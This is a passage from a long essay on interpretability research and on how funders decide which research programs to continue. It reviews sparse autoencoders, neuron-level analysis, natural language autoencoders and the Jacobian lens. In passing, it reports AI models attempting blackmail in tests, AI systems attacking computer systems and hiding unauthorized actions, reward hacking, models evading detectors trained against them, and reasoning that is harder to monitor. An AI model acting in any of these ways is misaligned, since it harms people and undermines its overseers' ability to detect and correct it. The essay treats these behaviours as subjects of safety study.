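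Gao gave more specific evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads (separate attention calculations) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. By late 2025 Gao's team could explain behavior of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team did this by training new, small models designed to be easier to read, and most parts of those models were still less clear than the parts it had singled out. Gao's next goal was a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

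One commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal made sense. The commenter argued that no person can keep track of all the detail in a large model, and that answering even one question with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. If the aim was only a good approximate answer, the commenter found it hard to see how the work differed from pragmatic interpretability, but still wanted it to continue because it seemed more likely to apply to very different systems. Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods have a built-in limit. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding problems, the model may learn to evade the detector while the problems remain, and a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

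These arguments support funding some ambitious research, as Google DeepMind also accepted, but they offer little support for SAEs. Gao's own progress came from a different method, and wanting to understand networks fully is no reason to prefer a tool that loses part of what it is meant to explain.

### Exploring first and checking afterwards

Lindsey disagreed with Google DeepMind about when an objective task is useful. He values one as a final check but finds it little help along the way, and he is wary of concentrating on one too early. DeepMind describes his team of five as starting with an interesting question or a strange behavior and trying whatever comes to mind until it understands what is going on. One project he supervised began with the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction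 in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character. They then set themselves their first measurable task, which was to test whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak.

The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun in the same way. Somebody wondered what would happen if they pushed the model toward treating a test as real use, and found that it attempted blackmail more often. DeepMind's main example of a proxy task therefore came from a team that hadn't started with a proxy task. This example is good evidence for testing a discovery on a task before believing it, but much weaker evidence for choosing the task first.

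Google DeepMind replied that Lindsey's team had unusually good judgment and was often the first to look inside a new model, where there was nearly always something to find. It advised researchers without those advantages to explore for about two weeks and then look for a task that could prove them wrong.

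## Anthropic changes course and a case is made for returning to neurons, 2026

Lindsey had defended open-ended exploration when Google DeepMind turned to measurable tasks in 2025, but a year later his own team at Anthropic had also moved toward practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, he wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into readable components. Over the past year, it had shifted toward research it expected to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

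Nick Cammarata, who studied the cat-and-car neuron with Olah, had meanwhile concluded that networks hardly need splitting up. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that researchers had misread the evidence that turned them away from neurons. If he is right, they spent years building SAEs to split up networks that they could mostly have read directly. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

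### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Many safety checks depend on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey worries that these checks are becoming less reliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who see only a model's words may therefore miss more problems, which makes tools that inspect its internal activity more urgent.

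AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Anthropic had to explain such incidents to the public, and the explanation often depended on what the model had represented internally when it acted. Developers also want to predict how training will change a model's behavior. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because it may change behavior only in narrow contexts.

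These needs would justify the shift even if full decomposition were going well, because someone investigating an incident can't wait years for a complete theory. They therefore don't count as a second refutation of ambitious interpretability after DeepMind's.

### Turning activity into English

An SAE produces a list of features that somebody then has to name. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produces a few paragraphs of English instead. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model that researchers want to study. The verbalizer receives the list of values *h* from one point in that model and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the list. Training adjusts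 both to reduce the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt list. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is worse and the verbalizer earns a lower reward.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text up to each point, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. After training on the summaries, the descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the model's activity, and full training raised this to 60–80%. Korznikov's group had shown that SAEs can score well on reconstruction while finding the wrong features, so the other tests of NLAs matter more than this score.

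In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote the second line. The researchers changed *rabbit* to *mouse*, *habit* to *house* and *carrots* to *cheese* in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activity. The model then often ended the couplet with *mouse* or *house*, but the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

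A more useful result came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as someone whose first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The researchers could check the data directly, so this discovery doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

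Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the model that Marks's team had secretly trained to get high scores from a faulty scoring system. AI agents with an NLA found the cause of the model's misbehavior more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without seeing its training data, so DeepMind's objection about text search doesn't apply here.

NLAs also produce false details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who never appears in it. Such descriptions usually get the theme right, and a claim that recurs at several neighboring words is more likely to be true. An investigator can reasonably use an NLA for leads, but should not treat its output as a transcript of the model's thoughts. Claims that a model has noticed it is being tested are especially hard to check, because nobody can observe this directly. NLA descriptions mentioned such awareness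 more often in tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This pattern is what one would expect if the descriptions were accurate, but it is indirect evidence.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other new tool, the Jacobian lens, produces a list of words instead of a description. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here show how a slight change to each value in one layer would change the model's later activity. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text. Applying the average to a middle layer's activity gives the words that activity tends to promote, including words the model never writes.

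A few bad positions can make the average misleading. Suppose raising one value changes the score for *spider* by 2 at three positions but by −10 at a fourth, where the derivative is mostly noise. The average is −1, which has the wrong sign. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts similar activity into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and learns how much weight to give each table. In practice it mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. Without the fourth position, the average in the example is 2.

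Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. They ask readers to treat the result like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. Because the result only compares lenses, it doesn't show whether any of them works better than a linear probe on a safety task.

### What a cat and a car might share

Olah's team had looked for a property common to everything that made neuron 4e:55 fire and found none. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now says that a neuron in the same network responded to both cats and cars because it was detecting a V shape found in both.

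A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains how such a mistake could happen, using the example of a hypothetical instrument that measures entropy, a physical quantity related to disorder. Its reading rises when a gas gets warmer, and also when two different gases mix. Somebody who had never heard of entropy would think the instrument was measuring two unrelated things.

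If the V shape explains why the neuron responds to both cats and cars, other things with a V in them should activate it too. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes the same test for "sleekness", another property that cats and cars might share. If the neuron detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it, but the explainer reports that in experiments of this kind only cats and cars did. That result also counts against the idea that the neuron responds to any V. The neuron could still need a V together with something else, such as a particular texture, which researchers could test by removing the V from pictures of cats and cars.

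Cammarata makes a stronger argument about the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. That circuit carried a car detector's signal into neurons for dogs. He and Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. He now points out that no later neuron recovers it, which anyone with the network's weights can check. He never saw another such circuit and knows of nobody who has published one. He also argues against a conclusion he helped to establish, which makes his view more persuasive, though his employer would benefit if customers believed that models are readable.

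### InceptionV1, retrained

Almost no neuron in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same images, but with design changes that researchers adopted after the original to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. If lack of room made networks pack unrelated things together, the smallest versions would instead have had the most confusing neurons.

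This is good evidence that small size alone doesn't explain why InceptionV1 was confusing, but weaker evidence about networks in general. In the toy models of Elhage's group, superposition appeared when features were rare, and a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories may not need many rare features. Language has far more of them, including the names of millions of people and places.

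### Ninety percent of neuron poles

For language, Cammarata's main evidence is an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2–4%. Neurons had looked far less interpretable in 2023. Bricken's team scored the median neuron in its small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

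He credits both newer models and better tools. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated things. Often it was firing because the next word would be *boat*, which the tool had missed because it analyzed only earlier words. Another neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then came to detect *diy*, and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain *iy*. Cammarata calls this spread to related patterns recursive generalization, and thinks it explains most of what looks like an arbitrary mix of functions in a neuron.

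These examples also show how much the 90% depends on judgment. *iy* and "do it yourself" are related only through the step in between, and with enough steps almost any two things are related. Cammarata says the figure changes with how many weak responses one counts and what one treats as a single thing. He offers it as a rough indication because early readers wanted a number.

Counting poles separately also means that a high score can't rule out superposition. Suppose a network with two neurons stores four features, one on the positive side and one on the negative side of each neuron. Storing four features in two neurons is superposition, but the network would score 100% in this kind of audit because every pole represents exactly one feature. A high score does support Cammarata's practical conclusion, since researchers could read such a network directly without training an SAE.

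### Testing the descriptions

In November 2026 Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each word. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are polysemantic.

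They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model that read the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
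- Agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word pieces.

The third result is the most impressive, because a wrong description would be little help in writing such text. The first is easier to achieve, since random text is usually about something else. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both firing and non-firing passages, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms for every passage it correctly identified.

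Other groups had also been returning to neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In November, Jasmine Shone, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They used the Jacobian lens to study what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word *John* more likely. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

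Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. SAEs had similarly lost to linear probes. Unlike SAEs, though, neurons are already part of the model and need no additional training. Steering with neurons also worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. On this evidence, neurons could replace SAEs for exploring a model, but a trained classifier would still be better for a known problem.

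### Objections

Some researchers greeted Cammarata's essay as a major moment in the history of science, while others were unimpressed. Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher who had once tried to expose GPT-3 as a party trick, called it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Cammarata does call it a working hypothesis, and Goodfire's November study supplied some of the missing measurements. *Media Monitor* also reports an objection from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation. That could be true even if every neuron had a clear label, because labels don't explain how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

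The number of neurons involved is a serious obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a test of 23 open models measured how many neurons each must keep for its prediction error to rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9%. In the four families of ordinary models, which don't use experts, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, but the number rose:

| Family | Parameters, smallest and largest | Neurons needed per word or word piece |
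|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about 20 working weeks to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model uses for one word. AI agents could read them much faster, but somebody would still have to decide whether to trust the agents' summary. In the same test, the Qwen model in Goodfire's study kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count included an always-on expert that Goodfire had left untouched. None of this shows whether a neuron has one job. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% figure.

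Another reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behavior that nobody expected. Average prediction error over ordinary text is a poor guide to such behavior. If the behavior occurs in 0.1% of the text and the error there doubles, the average rises by only about 0.1%. The weak activations that Goodfire removed could therefore matter a great deal in the cases safety researchers care about.

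Neurons are also only part of a language model. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need other methods for attention and for the running total that passes from layer to layer. He considers neurons fairly tractable already, so Goodfire is not relying on them alone.

### Measurements that would decide between the two readings

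Cammarata's explanation and superposition make opposite predictions about which features share a neuron. Under superposition, sharing does least harm when two features rarely appear together, whether or not they are related. Under Cammarata's recursive generalization, features share a neuron because they are related, and related things tend to appear together. Researchers could train a language model on text in which they control how often topics occur together, then check whether topics that share a neuron tend to be similar or tend to occur apart. Repeating this with fewer neurons and rarer topics would show whether superposition becomes the main reason features share neurons when neurons are scarce.

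The 90% figure needs a baseline, because an auditor who is good at finding connections will find some by accident. Researchers should mix the examples that activate two randomly chosen neurons and present the mixture as if it came from one. The 90% is impressive if auditors who don't know which neurons are real find one main job in 10% of the mixtures, but it means very little if they find one in 80%.

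A search for circuits like the one in *Zoom In* would test superposition directly. Defenders of superposition need to find cases in which a network mixes an unrelated feature into several neurons and a later neuron recovers it. Removing the mixed-in signal should damage the later neuron's behavior. Several clear examples in a modern language model would refute Cammarata's general claim, even if most neurons were easy to read.

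### OpenAI and Goodfire

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about buying it or forming a partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. In mid-November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Goodfire to be one of four outside assessors working inside OpenAI.

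This suggests that a leading AI company wants better ways to look inside its models, but it is weak evidence that neurons are clean. Goodfire offers other things that OpenAI could use. In September it published *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), about probes that detect when a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Such probes can work even if each neuron has many jobs. A company as large as OpenAI could also sensibly pay for an idea that will probably fail, because it would gain so much if the idea worked.

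## Rules for when to stop a research program

A company can sensibly pay for research that will probably fail, but at some point it has to stop. Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have looked for a rule for deciding when, mostly using examples from physics and chemistry. Their rules help people judge how a program is doing, but not when to end it. To decide that, a funder also has to estimate what further research is likely to be worth.

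### Progress and degeneration

Karl Popper held that scientists should reject a theory once observations contradict it. Imre Lakatos objected that good scientists often keep such theories. Newton's theory got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, but astronomers kept using it for decades until Einstein's theory explained the difference.

In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Lakatos proposed judging a research program as a whole, meaning a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the assumptions around it. The program is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives one of his examples of each. Astronomers used Newton's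 theory to predict when and where Halley's comet would return. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society, and when it happened in Russia, they found an explanation afterward.

AI researchers build machines more often than they predict facts, so the test of novel prediction needs adapting. A reasonable equivalent is success at something the designers didn't specifically build in. GPT-3 met this standard when it attempted tasks from a short description. MYCIN's developers could have added a rule to reject a male patient with amniotic fluid, but the rule would have fixed only that mistake.

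Lakatos did not want researchers to drop a program just because it was behind. He thought a promising young one "should be sheltered for a while from a powerful established rival". The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, trailed its main rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905, when it explained why tiny particles in a liquid jiggle. Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating program could recover.

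### Feyerabend asks how long to wait

Paul Feyerabend replied in the same book that such standards have practical force only with a time limit, because otherwise nobody ever has to stop. But whatever the limit, one can still ask, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A limit will also lead people to abandon some programs that were about to recover, which was Lakatos's objection to Popper.

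Lakatos answered that he was appraising programs, not advising scientists or grant agencies. He said people could keep working on a degenerating program as long as they admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this position to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them, and considers Feyerabend's objection still unanswered.

The entry also describes an embarrassing case for Lakatos's side. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that the program that attributed IQ differences between groups to their environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large gains in IQ from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the supposedly degenerating program took the lead.

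Feyerabend was right that no single waiting period suits every program, but funders don't need one. They can end a grant because the money could pay for something else, without declaring the idea false. They can also decide in advance when to review the grant and what result would justify an extension, and accept that they will sometimes stop too early. In 1971 ARPA gave speech researchers five years and clear targets, but it had not settled what it would do if they succeeded.

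### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, two decisions that Lakatos's critics tended to treat as one. Accepting a theory means relying on it as if it were true, and Laudan thought people should accept the one that solves the most important problems now. Pursuing a theory means working on it to see where it leads. Von Eckardt (1990) explains in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* that Laudan thought it rational to pursue whichever program was improving fastest.

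DARPA's translation tests show how the decision to use a system can differ from the decision to fund research on it. In 1993 Systran preserved more of a text's meaning than Candide, scoring 0.743 against 0.670. But Candide's score had risen by 0.095 in a year, and Systran's by 0.057. By Laudan's standards, a translation office should have used Systran, and a research funder should have backed Candide.

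A rate of progress is hard to measure over a short period. For example, Systran fell from first place to last the following year, probably in part because the articles and judges had changed. The rule also works badly for a program that still lacks an input it needs, as neural networks did in the early 1970s. Von Eckardt also criticizes the rule, focusing on whether it was rational to pursue cognitive science.

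### Why a community should split its effort

Even if everyone agrees which program is better, it may be a mistake for everyone to work on it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains this with a story about chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Each chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose that method, and the problem remains unsolved.

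Suppose that if *n* people use a method, their chance of finding the answer is

*p*(1 − *e*⁻ᵏⁿ),

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited labor and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. If *N* people are available, and only one of the methods can work, the best number to put on the first method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

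With 20 chemists, a *k* of 0.1, and values of *p* of 60% for X-rays and 30% for models, the formula gives 13.5 chemists for X-rays. If 13 use X-rays and seven build models, their combined chance of success is 59%, compared with 52% if all 20 use X-rays. The twentieth X-ray chemist adds less than one percentage point, while the first model builder adds nearly three. With fewer than seven chemists, however, all of them should use X-rays.

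The result depends on how a method's chance of success changes as more people work on it. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If each method needs all 20 chemists to reach its full potential, splitting them 13 to seven lowers the chance of success from 60% to 52%. A funder therefore needs to know whether a small group could make useful progress. In 1970 a few people with small computers could have looked for a way to train a neural network's middle layer, but building Japan's Fifth Generation computers required a larger group.

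Laudan's distinction between accepting and pursuing a theory doesn't by itself lead scientists to divide their work between rival theories. Kitcher points out that someone who only wants to hold true beliefs would normally pursue the more likely theory as well. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, a LessWrong post, summarizes his argument that ambition can help, because scientists who want credit are more likely to choose neglected but plausible ideas, where they gain more from being pioneers.

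Michael Weisberg reports on a project page, also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon got very different behavior from Kitcher's model after slightly weakening two assumptions. These were that scientists know what everyone else is working on and that they know how each project's chances depend on the number of people working on it. Their finding is a good reason to doubt that scientists will spread themselves out efficiently without help. It doesn't undermine the case for a funder to spread them out, but funders rarely know *p* or *k* either. They can be fairly confident only that the last person added to a crowded program contributes less than the first.

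### Zollman's doctors

If researchers hear about the same discouraging result at the same time, they may all give up. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) studied this with a computer simulation. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the simulation as a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.

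Each doctor starts with a random opinion and prescribes the drug that seems better. After each round, the doctors update their opinions by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the doctors they are connected to. Only prescriptions of the new drug produce evidence about it, so if all the doctors go back to the old drug, they get no more evidence and the mistake becomes permanent.

In Zollman's simulations of doctors testing drugs, less connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right. When every doctor sees all the data, one unlucky batch of results can turn the whole group against the better drug. If the doctors instead form a ring and each sees only two neighbors' results, some are likely to keep trying that drug.

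Rosenstock and colleagues ran the simulation at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of settings. They found that isolation helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. Otherwise it slowed learning. Luck can hide a small difference between the options. Among 1,000 patients, a success rate of 50.1% means 501 successes on average and 49.9% means 499, but luck typically changes the count by about 16. If the new drug might work either 60% or 40% of the time, the averages are 600 and 400, and one batch is enough to tell which rate is right.

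*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) fits this finding. Its simulated groups settled on the wrong answer only in isolated cases, all on harder problems and in networks where everyone was connected. Zollman (2025) himself now summarizes the field as showing no simple relationship between network structure and belief.

Neural networks and SVMs performed almost equally well on handwritten digits, which came near the conditions in which isolating researchers from each other's results helps. ImageNet did not, because it had a clear winner. But a funder can do better than isolate researchers by paying for a larger test, which makes small differences easier to detect and lets researchers keep sharing their results.

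### Working out what a trial is worth

Consider a program that costs 30 and has a 10% chance of a payoff of 200. Its expected value is

0.10 × 200 − 30 = −10,

so a funder who has to decide now should refuse. The program would need a chance of at least 15% to be worth its cost.

Now suppose the funder can first pay 5 for a trial, which comes out positive for 70% of programs that work and 20% of programs that don't. Suppose also that there are 100 such programs, of which 10 work. The second column shows the results if the false positive rate rises to 50%.

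| | 20% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs with a positive trial | 7 | 7 |
| Other programs with a positive trial | 18 | 45 |
| Chance that a program works after a positive trial | 28% | 13% |
| Payoff from funding every positive | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Cost of funding every positive | 750 | 1,560 |
| Cost of 100 trials | 500 | 500 |
| Average result per program | +1.5 | −6.6 |

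With the better trial, a program that looked like a loss of 10 is worth 1.5, because the funder refuses 75 of the 100 programs and saves the 30 each would have cost. With the worse trial, even a positive result leaves the chance of success below 15%, so the funder should refuse every program and the 5 spent on the trial is wasted.

The trial is worth buying at this price only if its false positive rate is below about 26%. Between 26% and 44%, a positive result would justify funding the program if somebody else had already paid for the trial. Above 44%, the result should not change the decision even if the trial is free. A trial's value therefore depends on how well it distinguishes programs that work from those that don't, and passing it may mean very little. For example, SAEs that could hardly learn did almost as well as normal ones on the field's usual tests, so those tests had a high false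 positive rate.

The better trial rejects three of the 10 working programs, so a program that fails it still has a 4% chance of working. That chance is too low to justify spending 30, but failing the trial doesn't show that the idea is wrong. If a missing tool becomes available later, another trial may be worthwhile.

### The programs nobody remembers

The calculation began with a 10% chance of success, a figure that in practice has to be estimated. Estimates based on history can be too high, because people remember revived programs much better than those that stayed abandoned. Suppose researchers abandon 100 programs and later revive five. If historians write about all five revivals and only five of the other 95, half of the programs in their books are revivals. A funder who took the chance of success to be 50% would value the program above at +70, but at the true rate of 5% it is worth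 −20.

Lakatos's examples show survivorship bias. One of his models of persistence was William Prout's theory that all atoms are made of hydrogen. Its supporters held out against contrary measurements from 1815 to 1911 and, in Lakatos's account, won. Chemists who spent their careers defending theories that never recovered are seldom used as examples.

Kitcher is more careful and pairs a revival with a failure. In the 1920s and 1930s Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift, although physicists seemed to have shown that nothing could move continents. Geologists later accepted that continents move. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, after nearly every other chemist had given it up, and the theory was never revived. Kitcher thinks it was good for science that a few people persisted in both cases. He may be right, because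 a few people use few resources, but du Toit's success alone would be poor evidence for his view.

The record is also biased in the other direction. A good idea that nobody tries again after it is abandoned looks the same as a bad one, so the share of programs that revive may understate the share that could have worked. A better estimate would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every program one agency funded in a given year, and follow every program on it for several decades.

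### How well reviewers predict success

Funders mostly rely on expert reviewers instead of historical rates. The best large-scale evidence on how well reviewers predict success comes from medicine. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants whose review scores were one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. Reviewers could evidently predict success to some degree, though citations partly measure what other researchers already find interesting.

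Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2016, using only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%. Among these, the scores were poor at distinguishing the more productive grants from the less productive ones. Agencies often have money for only about one application in ten, so most of their hard choices fall within this group.

In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications and found no agreement about which were better. All 25 had eventually won funding, which made them harder to rank than a normal mix of strong and weak applications, but panels face the same difficulty when they choose among their best applications. Reviews are therefore more useful to funders for ruling out weak proposals than for choosing among strong ones.

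These studies concern individual grants that run for a few years, and reviewers probably find it harder to predict what a whole program will achieve over twenty years. The studies also followed only funded work, so they can't show how often reviewers rejected something that would have succeeded. A funder could find out by giving grants to a few randomly chosen rejected applicants and comparing their results with those of the applicants reviewers preferred.

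## How funders should judge interpretability now

Interpretability funders face much the same problem as the NIH. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, cut more than 800 applications to 101 and then funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If its reviewers are like the NIH's, the first cut was fairly reliable and the second much less so. But the larger decision is how much to spend on each kind of interpretability, and companies make much of that decision.

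### Who pays

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay for their own interpretability teams and don't publish the budgets, so staff numbers are the best guide to spending. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering neural networks. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* adds 30 to 60 for work that fits no other category, including pragmatic work. Goodfire guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world, while the podcast host Robert Wiblin puts the number in the hundreds. The figures differ partly because people disagree about who counts as an interpretability researcher. If each person costs $400,000 a year including computing, which is only an assumption, 200 people cost $80 million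 a year.

Outside grants are small by comparison. In its 2025 call for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million over five months. The grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million and covered 21 research areas, seven of which concerned the inside of models. Open Philanthropy noted that interpretability had seldom outperformed black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

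The detailed criteria in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* reflect that disappointment. Anyone using interpretability for a practical task had to compare it with the strongest black-box method available. Applicants looking for features had to say which weakness of SAEs they meant to fix, and the funder preferred new approaches over small improvements in a score.

The UK AI Security Institute's fund has awarded over £27 million in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Interpretability is only one of the 11 research priorities listed in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. The fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and CIFAR, the Canadian institute that supported Hinton's group when neural networks were out of fashion. The UK institute first said that another round would open in the summer, but it now says on its website that a similar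 program in 2026 is unlikely, so a research group can't easily plan several years of work around the fund.

Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, has the most specific test. Its 2026 pilot program offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting and correcting deception by language models. It wants tools that outperform methods that work without access to a model's weights, and it also welcomes evidence that ordinary training consistently does better. It won't pay for new SAE designs unless the researchers measure their effect on monitoring or steering a model. "Meaningful progress", which the call doesn't define, may lead to a much larger investment. A separate Schmidt Sciences call, on trustworthy AI, offered up to $5 million per project.

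Investors have put in larger sums. Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, which included Anthropic, and a $150 million round in February 2026. The investors can make money if Goodfire's tools help customers with genomics or debugging, so their confidence is weak evidence that the work will make advanced AI safer.

### The case for more money

The best-known argument for expanding interpretability research comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He described a race between interpretability and the models it is meant to explain. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would be likely to reveal flaws such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and he would "bet strongly" on having it within 5 to 10 years. But he also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive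 in 2026 or 2027. He therefore urged other companies to expand their teams and academics to join in, since much of the work doesn't need huge amounts of computing.

By Amodei's own dates, the scan would arrive three to nine years after the AI it was meant to check. He hoped that restricting chip exports to China would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but even two years would not be enough. He could reply that partial progress also helps, and Anthropic's goal for 2027 was more modest, to reliably detect most problems in a model. But his argument mainly shows how valuable success would be, and a funder also needs to know whether more money would bring it sooner, for which the argument gives much less support.

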